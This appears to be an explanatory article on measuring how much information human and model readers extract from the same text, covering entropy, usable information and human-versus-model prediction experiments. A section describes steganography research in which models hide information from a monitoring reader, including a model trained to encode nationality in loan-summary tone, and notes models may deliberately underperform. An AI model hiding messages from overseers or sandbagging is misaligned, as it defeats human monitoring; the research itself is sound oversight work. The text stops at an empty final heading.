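# Measuring the information gap between human and model readings of the same text

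## Two readers of one text

People increasingly share the work of reading with large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions about it, follow it as instructions or grade it. A person and a model may get different amounts of information from the same words. Researchers measure that difference in several ways, most of which use the units of information theory, the mathematics of messages that the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

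A small example comes from using one model to grade another's writing. One yes-or-no grading prompt reads "Is the response understandable?" and another uses the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend". In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of reworded prompts to three annotators, who rated them 76 out of 100 on average for requiring the same evaluation. They then gave five wordings of each prompt to five models, with the models' randomness turned almost off, and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all judgments match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. Repeated runs of one fixed prompt gave a kappa of 0.89, while the five wordings of the understandability question gave an average of 0.31 across the five models.

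People did better than the models with the same rewordings. Ten hired annotators reached a kappa of 0.80 over a range of grading tasks, while the models averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task (its running text gives 0.24). The human figures cover only 650 items, and Subasic and colleagues normalised them to a scale from 0 to 1, so it is clearer that people did better than by how much. Other tests have found models to be much more consistent. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 decision prompts with reworded versions and detected no reliable shift in the choices of four models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) measured the consistency of five leading models' moral judgments under paraphrase at 0.90 to 1.00.

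A model that answers the two grading questions differently has not necessarily made a mistake. Subasic and colleagues point out that the phrase "clear *and easy*" suggests that ease is in doubt, which may raise the standard for answering yes. On that account, the model is responding to information in the wording that the annotators disregarded. Measuring how much information the wording contains requires some definitions.

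### The units

A bit is the information a reader gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails.

Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits needed to identify which outcome occurred. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions always identify the outcome. If the four have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits, because asking about the most likely outcome first means that one question is enough half the time. The general formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over all outcomes.

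A reader's surprisal at an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to it beforehand. If the next word is "bank", a person who gave it a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a model that gave it a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits a reader with unlimited ability can learn about one variable from another. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once the reader knows Y. Suppose four colleagues are equally likely to have written an unsigned note, and two of them use British spelling and two American. Before reading the note, the reader has 2 bits of uncertainty about the writer. The spelling leaves two possible writers, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it gives the reader 1 bit of information about the writer.

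These definitions don't refer to meaning. Weaver warned in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, to Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, that information in this sense "must not be confused with meaning", and that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. Shannon deliberately left meaning out because he considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem. The theory needs one more component to describe two sentences that mean the same thing.

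### Meaning and wording

That ingredient is a grouping of texts into classes. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (Niu and Zhang, 2024) treats synonymy as a partition in which every text belongs to exactly one class and all the texts in a class share a meaning. Two sentences about a woman receiving good news, one with "happy" and the other with "joyful", fall into the same class. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) applies the same structure to prompts. An evaluator assigns each prompt to an intent, so "What's the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" get the same label. A second rule groups answers, so "three" and "3" count as one response.

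Let T be the text and M its meaning class. If the text fixes the meaning, then anyone who knows T also knows M, and the pair (T, M) has the same entropy as T alone. The entropy of any pair is the entropy of one member plus what remains in the other once the first is known. It follows that

H(T) = H(M) + H(T|M).

The first term on the right is the information in the meaning. The second is the wording information, the bits needed to specify which of several texts with the same meaning somebody wrote.

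In a hypothetical office, every note announces an event on one of four days, Monday to Thursday. The writer chooses "meeting" or "session", "starts" or "begins", and whether to put "on" before the day, which gives eight phrasings for each day. If all 32 possible notes are equally likely, each carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, 2 for the day and 3 for the phrasing.

The split still holds for real distributions, which are less even. Niu and Zhang describe a source with six texts in four meaning classes, where two texts each have their own class and the other four form two pairs. The entropy of the text is 2.471 bits and that of the meaning is 1.971. The half-bit difference arises because the message comes from one of the pairs half the time, and the writer then chooses evenly between two wordings. The entropy of the meaning can never exceed the entropy of the text. Sivan and Tsodyks (2024),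 in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, apply the same split to spoken stories, where one clause of 38.3 bits contained 13.9 bits of meaning and 24.4 of wording.

The equation holds only if the text fixes the meaning. Sivan and Tsodyks assume it does once the context is known, though they grant that "I hate you" can mean anything from hate to love. If the text is still ambiguous, we have to add the remaining uncertainty about its meaning, H(M|T), to the left side, which gives H(T) + H(M|T) = H(M) + H(T|M). For example, if half the office takes "next Thursday" to mean this week and half the week after, 1 bit of uncertainty about the meaning remains even after everyone has read the phrase.

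### Where the gap lies

It might seem that the difference between two readers should now follow by subtraction. It doesn't, because the two readers hold the same string.

Suppose Ann and Ben write the office notes equally often, and Ann always writes "begins" where Ben always writes "starts". The mutual information between a note and its writer is then 1 bit. That figure depends only on the notes and their writers, not on who reads them. Any reader, human or machine, who knows every habit and draws every inference gets that 1 bit from the page. Subtracting one reader's mutual information from another's therefore always gives zero.

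Actual readers differ in how much they can extract from a text, so a measure of the gap has to include the reader's ability. A new employee who has never noticed the habit learns nothing about the writer from the verb, while a model that has processed thousands of the office's notes may identify the writer every time. Usable information, called V-information in the technical literature, is the number of bits about a stated question that a reader of limited ability can get from a text. The reading gap is the model's usable information minus the person's for the same question. In the example, the gap is 1 bit for "who wrote this?" and zero for "which day?", since both readers get all 2 bits about the day. The gap is negative when the person gets more information than the model. For example, an employee may know exactly where to go from the words "the usual room", while the model can't tell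 which room is meant.

Surprisal is not an adequate substitute, even though it varies from reader to reader, because it measures how badly a reader predicted the text. A reader can predict a text badly and still learn nothing about the question. A line of random letters, for example, has high surprisal for every reader but gives no information about who wrote the note or when the meeting is.

The office notes illustrate the differences between four quantities that are easy to confuse when people say a model "gets more" out of a text. Suppose the model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes the note, preserves the choice of noun and verb but loses the optional "on". Suppose also that the model's reply copies the noun and is otherwise the same for every wording.

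| Quantity | In the office notes |
|---|---|
| Room for information in the wording | 3 bits: noun, verb and "on" |
| What the model's internal state keeps of the wording | 2 bits: noun and verb |
| What affects the model's output | 1 bit: the noun |
| What bears on the overseer's question, "who wrote this?" | 1 bit: the verb |

The last two rows count the same number of bits, but not the same bits. Someone who varied the wording and compared the replies would find that the noun matters, but would miss the verb, which identifies the writer. The first row is an upper limit on the others, since no reader can get more information from the wording than it can carry, but it doesn't show how much a reader actually gets.

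Experiments show that a model's output can differ from the answer its internal state favours. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested five wordings of one counting instruction on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. The right count was 10. The original wording produced 14, two others produced 8, and two produced 10. The researchers also read off the number that the internal state favoured as it entered a late layer. That number was 10 for the original wording, although the model answered 14. For the two wordings that produced the right answer, it was 10 in one case and 8 in the other. This is one small model on one odd task, and such a readout may miss differences that the state contains. Still, the result is a clear reason not to infer a model's answer from what a researcher can read inside it.

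To find out what affects a model's output, a researcher has to change something and observe the result. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked models how far they agreed with policy statements, then reworded the statements without changing what they proposed, for example from active to passive. In Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model of one family, rewording typically moved the answer by 0.63 to 1.23 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.1 to 2.3 points for switching to a different policy. The researchers then copied internal states from the run on the original statement into the run on the reworded one. Substitutions in the middle-to-late layers did the most to restore the original answer, so a state at that depth is enough to carry the effect of the wording to the output. The method does not show where in the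 model the effect begins.

### Who decides what counts as the same

The classes of meaning depend on the purpose for which people draw them. If the office's booking clerk puts meetings in one room and sessions in another, "meeting" and "session" no longer mean the same thing to the clerk. The 32 notes then fall into eight classes of four. The total is still 5 bits, but 3 of them now count as meaning and 2 as wording. Kunievsky and Evans take this dependence on purpose further than most people would. In their framework, a question about a coin toss and a question about the sign of a random number can share an intent if the answer to each should be a 1 or a 0 with even odds.

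In ordinary language, context also affects whether two sentences mean the same thing. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, notes that "we met at the club" and "we met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is not, say, a sports club. Readers will usually take "my chihuahua is sick" and "my dog is sick" as the same message, but not "I dislike chihuahuas" and "I dislike dogs." Expertise matters too, since many readers treat "accurate" and "precise" as interchangeable, but anyone who calibrates instruments does not.

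The time and attention a reader can give also affect what they take from a text. People tend to forget exact wording quickly, as Sivan and Tsodyks observe, and can lose some of the meaning with it. In one of their stories, a boy gets cramps during a "50-yard dash", a swimming race that starts from a pier. Many participants in a memory experiment took it for a running race, and usually failed to recall the later line in which the boy starts to go down. GPT-4 made the same mistake when it paraphrased the story, and described a runner who begins to sink. The running and swimming stories therefore belong to one class for a hurried reader, but a careful reader would separate them.

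Judges also disagree with one another, and their graded judgments do not divide texts neatly into classes. Classes require that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, but "close enough" does not guarantee this. A chain of small rewordings can lead from "my chihuahua is sick" through "my dog is sick" and "my pet is unwell" to "an animal is unwell". Each step is acceptable, yet the first and last sentences are plainly different. Anyone who builds a set of meaning-equivalent texts therefore has to choose a purpose, a group of judges and a threshold, and a figure for wording information means little without them.

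These distinctions matter for AI oversight because much of it consists of people reading a model's answers, the instructions one model passes to another, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. People group these messages by what they mean to a human reader. If a model can use more of the wording than people can, two messages that look the same to them may affect the model differently, so they can approve a message's meaning without knowing its effect.

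Subasic and colleagues used one model as a judge to rank four others. On a test of factual question answering, rewording the judge's prompt changed the rank positions in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. On one dialogue test, the ranking never changed. In a separate analysis, they coded 50 judge prompts for six features of wording, such as formality and how the prompt describes the judge's role. None of the six consistently raised agreement between models, so a person comparing the prompts by eye would have had little basis for predicting which ones would do so.

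## Usable information and the gap between readers

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formally defined usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, calling it predictive V-information. V is the family of readers that the researcher allows.

### Scoring readers with and without the text

The definition treats reading as forecasting. A reader assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and its score is the average surprisal of the true answer. Machine-learning researchers call this score log loss, and lower is better. The calculation has four steps, where T is the text and Y is the answer.

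1. Choose the family V. It could contain every version of one neural network that training can produce, for instance.
2. Find the lowest log loss that any reader in V can achieve without the text. Call it H_V(Y).
3. Find the lowest log loss that any reader in V can achieve with the text. Call it H_V(Y|T).
4. Subtract the second loss from the first: I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

Xu and colleagues place one condition, called optional ignorance, on the family V. For every forecast a reader in V can make, V must also contain a reader who makes that forecast regardless of the text. Because ignoring the text is always an option, having it never raises the lowest loss. Usable information is therefore never negative, and it is zero when the text and the answer are unrelated.

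For Ann and Ben's notes, the lowest loss on "who wrote this?" is 1 bit without the note. With the note, the loss falls to zero if V includes a reader who knows their verb habits, but stays at 1 bit if every reader in V ignores verbs. Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information when V contains every possible function from texts to forecasts. If V contains only simple linear forecasts, usable information reduces to a version of R², the usual measure of how well a straight line fits data.

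The arrow in the formula matters because usable information, unlike mutual information, can differ by direction. Some things are easy to work out in one direction and very hard in the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same distinction to models' internal states, which can hold a lot of information about a property in a form so convoluted that a simple reader can use little of it.

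Encryption shows how far the two kinds of information can diverge. Suppose the office encrypts its notes with RSA, a common cipher with a public encryption key. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover every note, so the encrypted notes have the same mutual information with the writer, the day or anything else as the originals. A person or an ordinary language model would get almost nothing from them, so their usable information falls to about zero. The example requires a cipher that unlimited computation can break. Some ciphers use a random secret key as long as the message, and without the key their output has no Shannon information about the message either.

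Decrypting the notes brings the usable information back. This violates the data processing inequality, the rule in Shannon's theory that no computation on a text can increase its mutual information with anything else. Xu and colleagues see the violation as an advantage because it explains why putting data into a more convenient form helps. It also means that translating a text for its reader, for example, can narrow a reading gap without adding any facts.

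A more capable reader may get less usable information from a text, because usable information measures what the text adds to the reader's knowledge. Enlarging V cannot raise either loss, but it may lower the loss without the text more than the loss with it. An employee who already knows that the meeting is on Wednesday gains nothing about the day from the note, while a newcomer gains 2 bits.

### Bits from a single text

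V-information is an average over many texts. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a version for single texts, pointwise V-information or PVI. Let g be the best reader without the text and g′ the best reader with it. For a text t with the true answer y,

PVI(t → y) = log₂ g′[t](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where ∅ stands for a blank in place of the text.

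On a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, each reader starts by giving the true answer a probability of 0.5. If a model raises this to 0.9 after reading the text and a person raises it to 0.6, the model gains log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits and the person gains log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.263 bits. The reading gap for this text is the difference, 0.585 bits.

Both readers favoured the correct answer on that text, but they won't always. When the model gives 0.9 to the wrong answer, it loses 2.322 bits. If it is right nine times in ten, as its confidence implies, it gains 0.531 bits on average. A person who gives 0.6 to their answer and is right six times in ten gains 0.029 bits on average. The average gap over the whole set is then 0.502 bits, somewhat less than on the single text, so a figure from one favourable example can overstate the average.

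To estimate these quantities for a model, Ethayarajh and colleagues train one copy of it on texts paired with their answers and another on the answers alone, with an empty string in place of each text. They then compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the true answers on new examples. An example can score below zero, because a text can mislead a reader who benefits from texts on average. In a test of grammatical judgment, the sentence "Cynthia chewed." scored −3.510 bits for BERT-base, a small language model. The dataset labels the sentence ungrammatical, but the researchers suspect that the label is wrong.

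Their method also shows which parts of a text a model uses. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. When the first sentence implied the second, BERT-base got an average of 1.188 bits from the pair and 1.130 bits after the researchers shuffled the words. It got 0.573 bits from the second sentence alone, probably because the people who wrote the second sentences left clues in their choice of words. A model can therefore get a lot of usable information from a text without reading it as its writers intended.

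Researchers can also measure what one part of a text adds to another. In a dataset of abusive posts, a list of 50 offensive words contained 0.490 bits of usable information about the posts' labels, out of 0.724 bits for the full text. To find out how much of this was negative sentiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues gave one copy of a model only the sentiment and another copy both the sentiment and the offensive words. The words still added 0.482 bits. The same design could isolate the usable part of wording information by giving both copies a plain restatement of a message and only one the original as well. Any gain from adding the original would come from what the restatement left out.

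### Replacing log loss with other scores

Log loss requires a full set of probabilities from each reader, which are often hard to get or compare. Some commercial models don't provide their probabilities, and differences in style between models can distort comparisons. An overseer may also care more about how often a reader is right than about its exact confidence.

For these reasons Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, let researchers replace log loss with any score, or utility, they choose. Their generalised V-information is the best average utility a family of readers can achieve with the text, minus the best it can achieve without it. If the utility is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the right answer, this is ordinary V-information. If the utility is 1 for a right answer and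 0 for a wrong one, it is the gain in accuracy from having the text.

Their subject is steganography, the practice of hiding a message in text that looks innocent. They compare a Receiver, which may know how to read the hidden message, with a Sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability that does not. Each answers the same question with and without the text. The gap between the two readers is

Δ = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel),

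where I is each reader's gain. With the model as Receiver and a person as Sentinel, this is the reading gap. It has the units of the utility, so an accuracy gap comes in percentage points and a log-loss gap in bits.

Dividing the gap by the Receiver's gain gives a normalised version, 1 − I(Sentinel)/I(Receiver). A value of 0 means the readers gain equally, and 1 means only the Receiver gains. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the normalised gap is 0.585/0.848, or 0.69. The ratio is undefined if the Receiver gains nothing and can be misleading if it gains very little.

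### How the gap behaves in tests

All the readers that Anwar and colleagues tested were language models, so their results concern the measure and are little evidence about people. In one test, both readers were copies of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and the texts were the model's own written reasoning on school mathematics problems. The Receiver saw the original reasoning, while the Sentinel saw a version with some words unreadable. With every word readable, each copy gained about 59 percentage points of accuracy. With half the words unreadable, the Sentinel gained 35 points, for a normalised gap of about 0.41. With nine in ten unreadable, it gained nothing, and the normalised gap reached 1.

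The size of the gap also depended on the question. In a variant of the test, the Sentinel could read the numbers but none of the words. When both readers were asked for the answer to the mathematics problem, the gap was 0.7 percentage points. When they were asked whether the text contained a remark about being evaluated, which the researchers had inserted into some of the reasoning texts, the gap was 44.8 points. An overseer who had tested only the first question would have concluded that the two readers were practically equal.

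Anwar and colleagues made the Sentinel keep reasoning about the text up to a set length before it answered. As they raised that length, the gap shrank, and the Sentinel more often worked out explicitly what the unfamiliar terms meant. Any figure for the gap therefore holds for a particular amount of effort, whether the reader is a model or a person.

Several gaps were negative. The researchers replaced the Sentinel with Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family, and gave it the whole text.

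| Questions | Reader | Right without the text | Right with the text | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Larger model | 32% | 91% | 59 |
| School mathematics | Smaller model | 15% | 93% | 78 |
| Harder multiple choice | Larger model | 44% | 71% | 27 |
| Harder multiple choice | Smaller model | 30% | 62% | 32 |

The gap was −19 points on the mathematics problems and −5 on the multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice questions, the smaller model gained more only because it started from a lower baseline, and it was still well behind after reading the text. A negative gap is therefore not enough to show that the second reader understands the text better. Reports of a gap should also include both readers' accuracies with and without the text.

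Anwar and colleagues also tested a cue that any capable reader could pick up. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications whose tone differed with the applicant's nationality, which determined the decision in this artificial dataset. The original model, without this training, served as the Sentinel. They describe the result as a gap of zero, but the normalised gap was zero on only one of the two questions. On nationality, it was 0.00 because neither reader got any usable information from the summary. On the loan decision, it was −1.00 because the Sentinel gained twice as much usable information from the text, although both readers reached 88% accuracy. The test supports the narrower claim that an open cue gives the Receiver no advantage. It also shows that a gap of zero can mean either that both readers got the information or that neither did.

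A large gap can be ambiguous too. In another test, the Receiver was a version of GPT-4.1 that had learned to write text that others found hard to read. GPT-5, as Sentinel, often returned an empty answer, which the formula counts as a failure to get information, although GPT-5 may have been unwilling rather than unable to do the task. With the most heavily trained Receiver, the normalised gap for GPT-5 was 1.00, up from 0.65 one training stage earlier, but the raw gap had fallen from 56 points to about 24 because the Receiver had become much worse at recovering the answer. Someone who saw only the normalised figures would think the Receiver's advantage had grown.

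A weak Sentinel can also produce a positive gap when nobody has hidden anything. This is a problem for detecting steganography, where the researcher wants to know whether a message was hidden on purpose, but less so for the reading gap, which covers any difference in what the readers can get from the text. A gap between a model and a person may come from intent, specialist vocabulary or the person's fatigue, and the researcher cannot tell which from the number alone.

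### Putting a person in the formula

Anwar and colleagues suggest using human readers, or models that approximate human comprehension, as the Sentinel. The gap would then measure decision-relevant information that people can't access. To calculate it in bits, a researcher has to get probabilities or answers from people.

The direct way to measure what people learn from a text is to ask how likely they think each answer is, before and after they read it, and score them by log loss. This works only as well as people can express their uncertainty. Someone who identifies the writer of every office note, but never claims more than 60% confidence, scores 0.263 bits per note on an even two-way question, despite having learned the full bit. Overconfidence distorts the score more, since a single probability of zero on the true answer makes the loss infinite. Researchers can prevent this by setting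 a floor under the probabilities, but the floor then affects the result. With a floor of 1%, a confident mistake on an even question lowers the total score by 5.64 bits, more than five perfect answers can offset.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) measured, in bits, how much usable information product listings on the online marketplace Etsy contained for human and machine readers. For the machine measurement, GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass over each listing. The researchers then trained copies of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. Listings from before the release of ChatGPT contained 0.645 bits of usable information about the decision, and later listings contained 0.788, an increase of 0.143.

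To measure usable information for human readers, Frey and Ethayarajh hired people to make choices about listings from both periods. Participants also estimated how likely another person who had the listing would be to recover their choice. By this measure, the later listings contained 0.015 bits less usable information than the earlier ones (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.044 to 0.014). The researchers call the result consistent with negligible harm to human readers, "albeit not dispositive".

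The two changes are in the same unit and concern the same listings, but their difference isn't quite a reading gap, because the machine figure is about the machine's decision and the human figure is about the person's own. The human figure also relies on people's estimates of how predictable they are, which may be wrong. The earlier and later listings also differ in meaning, since they describe different products and the median length rose from 123 to 245 words. When Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini reword the old listings while keeping the facts, machine-usable information rose by only 0.019 bits, so rewording of that kind accounts for little of the increase.

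### From accuracy to bits

Most studies of human readers record answers without probabilities. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns their accuracy into a minimum number of bits. If there are N equally likely options and the reader's error rate is e, then

I ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e.

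The first term is the uncertainty before reading. The second is the uncertainty about whether the reader's answer is right. The third is the uncertainty about which of the other N − 1 options is right when the reader is wrong. The formula equals the score of someone who knows the reader's error rate, e, puts a probability of 1 − e on the reader's answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other options. With four options and 75% accuracy, the minimum is 2 − 0.811 − 0.396 = 0.793 bits. At 25% accuracy, which is chance, it is zero.

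The same result can look quite different in bits and in percentage points. With two options, going from 50% to 60% accuracy raises the minimum by only 0.029 bits. Anwar and colleagues ran a coin-tracking test in which the Receiver was right essentially every time and the Sentinel, with half the words unreadable, was right 90.6% of the time. If heads and tails were equally likely, the minimum is 1 bit for the Receiver and 0.55 for the Sentinel. This gap of about nine percentage points corresponds to 0.45 bits, because eliminating the last few errors removes all the remaining uncertainty.

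Subtracting the person's minimum from the model's doesn't give a minimum for the gap, because the person may have got more than their minimum. Suppose two people are each right 60% of the time on an even yes-or-no question. One is always 60% sure and gets 0.029 bits per question. The other knows the answer for certain one time in five, guesses the rest of the time, and gets 0.2 bits. If readers always choose the answer they think more likely and their confidence matches their success rate, 0.2 bits is also the most that 60% accuracy allows. Under the same assumptions, a model with 90% accuracy gets between 0.531 and 0.8 bits, so the gap between that model and a person at 60% could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.77 bits.

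### What makes human figures uncertain

V-information is defined by the best reader in a family. For a model, training approximates that reader fairly well, although researchers can't guarantee that they have found the optimum. They can't search over people in the same way. They observe particular people with particular instructions and limited time, and better training or pay might raise those people's scores. If researchers underestimate what people could get from a text, they overestimate the reading gap. They underestimate the gap when a poor prompt brings out less than the model can do, or when the model deliberately underperforms.

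The researcher also chooses the family. Office veterans and new employees differ in how much they can infer about the writer from the verb, so pooling them gives a result that describes neither group. A researcher has to say whose reading the human figure represents and how long those people had.

People are harder than models to test repeatedly. A researcher can show a model the same text many times, and the model keeps no memory between runs. A person who has read the text can't then answer as if they hadn't. A study must therefore either ask each person for a forecast before they read, which may affect how they read, or use a separate group for the condition without the text, which adds differences between groups.

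Small samples add further uncertainty. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with the correct answers evenly split, and get 60 right. The usual 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 50% to 70%, and the corresponding minimum information runs from roughly zero to 0.12 bits. Xu and colleagues prove a general limit on the sampling error of V-information, but it's too loose to help here. With a 1% floor on probabilities and 100 examples, one part of their limit exceeds 3 bits at 90% confidence, even though each question has only 1 bit to learn. The limit tightens with more examples or a simpler family of readers.

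Even a precise measurement of the gap applies only to the question and circumstances tested. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, a text can have zero gap on all of them and a positive gap on another. They also prove that missing background can hide a gap. Suppose a text contains a hidden signal, which only the Receiver can read, showing whether today's answer is the same as yesterday's. If the test leaves out yesterday's answer, the signal doesn't help the Receiver and the gap is zero. Once the Receiver can look up yesterday's answer, it knows today's with certainty, while the Sentinel knows no more than before.

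## How many bits a text holds, and how many are wording

Usable information always concerns a question, such as who wrote a note. Researchers can also count the bits in a text without posing a question, by measuring how well a reader predicts each letter or word from what came before. The reader's average surprisal per letter is the number of bits per letter that the text contains for that reader. People have played such prediction games since at least 1951, and language models get most of their training by predicting text, so prediction is an obvious way to compare people with models.

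### Guessing and betting on the next letter

If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* calculates how far simple statistics lower that figure. Letter frequencies alone reduce it to 4.03 bits, the frequencies of letter pairs to 3.32 and word frequencies to 2.14. These statistics leave out most of grammar, idiom and the subject of the passage. English speakers know a great deal about all three, so Shannon used people to measure the information in text.

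The player saw the start of a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right, then moved on to the one after. In one run of 102 symbols, the player was right on the first guess 79 times and needed more than five guesses only eight times. Shannon then replaced each letter with the number of guesses it took, which turned the text into a string of mostly 1s. An exact copy of the player could turn the numbers back into the text by making the same guesses, so the numbers hold all the information in the original.

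If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy per letter, H, lies between two bounds:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

Guess counts give only a range for the bits per letter because they don't show how confident the player was. Suppose a player needs one guess for three letters in four and two guesses for the rest. They may be 75% sure of their first guess every time, which gives the upper bound of 0.811 bits per letter. Or they may know half the letters for certain and find two options equally likely for each of the others, which gives the lower bound of 0.5 bits.

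With about 100 letters of context, Shannon's bounds on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, though he believed from rough calculations that it also held for his human data.

Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets, which show confidence directly. The player divides all their money among the 27 symbols, and the game pays 27 times whatever they put on the right one. In the long run, the best strategy is to bet in proportion to one's probabilities. If a player starts with 1 unit of money and has Sₙ after n letters, their average surprisal is

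log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ.

Someone who always bets half their money on the right letter multiplies it by 13.5 each time, which gives 4.755 − 3.755 = 1 bit per letter.

Betting on 27 symbols at a time is slow, and Cover and King's players took about five hours to get through 75 characters. When Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) tried a similar game online in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, most participants gave up. The researchers went back to guessing and collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people. They concluded that a stable estimate may need as many as 1,000 predictions at each context length (Shannon had 100), and that smaller samples can give figures that are too low.

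| Experiment | Readers | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | One or two people (accounts differ) | Biography | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | 12 people | The same biography | 1.29 to 1.90 |
| Cover and King | 2 people | Psychology book | 1.26 and 1.30 |
| Ren and colleagues | 683 people | Newspaper sentences | 1.41 at best, 1.22 by extrapolation |
| Sivan and Tsodyks | Llama-3.1-70B, a language model | Spoken stories | 0.9 |

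The model's figure is lower than most of the human ones, but the texts differ, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to the reader. It does show that people's figures for the same text vary a lot.

A reader's surprisal also includes the reader's mistakes. Someone who is 90% sure of heads on every toss of a fair coin averages 1.74 bits of surprisal per toss, although the coin has only 1 bit of entropy. The other 0.74 bits come from misplaced confidence. By this measure, the same text contains more bits for a worse predictor.

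### People and models on the same text

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports what appears to be the first like-for-like comparison of people and models on ordinary web text. Sixty people guessed the next token, the unit in which models read and write. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the vocabulary in this experiment had about 50,000 of them. The players made 18,530 guesses in total, one for each token, and saw the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player.

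Practice didn't help much. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. The gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, so unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of it. But that filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so it's unclear why the gap shrank.

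Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A reader with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the players compared two at a time. They saw the start of a text, the token that really came next and an alternative from GPT-2 small, an early language model. They then rated how likely one of the two was to be the real one, using eleven settings from 1% to 99%.

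Because probabilities add up to 1, comparisons with the right token are enough to recover its probability. Suppose that there are only three tokens, "bank", "shop" and "river", and that "bank" came next. If a player thinks "shop" is half as likely as "bank" and "river" a quarter as likely, the relative likelihoods are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. The player's probability for "bank" is therefore 1/1.75, or 0.57, and their surprisal is 0.81 bits. In general, for a right token y,

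h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x)/h(y)],

where h is the player's probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To avoid asking 50,000 questions per token, the researchers drew about ten alternatives from GPT-2, which mostly proposes likely tokens. They then divided each ratio by the probability that GPT-2 would propose that alternative, so that its favourites did not count for too much.

Drawing the alternatives from a model created an incentive problem. A player who believed that GPT-2's proposals looked just like real text should answer 50% every time, whatever they thought of the two options. The researchers therefore weighted the payoffs so that players would score best, on average, by reporting their own ratio for the two tokens, but some players found the scoring hard to understand.

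The 1,640 comparisons covered 120 tokens and put human perplexity above that of every model in the test, including one with only two layers. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier version of the study, gives an idea of the size. At 4.5 characters per token, Shannon's bounds correspond to a perplexity between 7 and 60, and the new estimate fell outside that range, on the high side. A perplexity of 60 is 5.9 bits per token. GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29, or 4.9 bits, on a similar collection of text. (The earlier version also put GPT-3's accuracy at 49%, where the later paper has 56%.)

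The human estimate could be too low or too high. It assumes that all players share one set of probabilities, and it rests on few tokens. With few alternatives for each token, the method tends to miss the rare large ratios that dominate the sum, which makes perplexity look too low. When researchers tested it on models whose true surprisal they knew, its estimates were as much as 0.5 bits too low. But poor calibration, the coarse settings and the confusing payoffs make people look worse than they are. I would put more weight on the estimate's agreement with Cover and King, whose players' scores convert to perplexities of about 56 to 375.

 

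Commenters on the earlier version also objected that a few hours of an unfamiliar game may not bring out the predictions people's brains make in ordinary reading. More practice would test that, but nobody in the study played for more than a few hours.

### What better prediction shows

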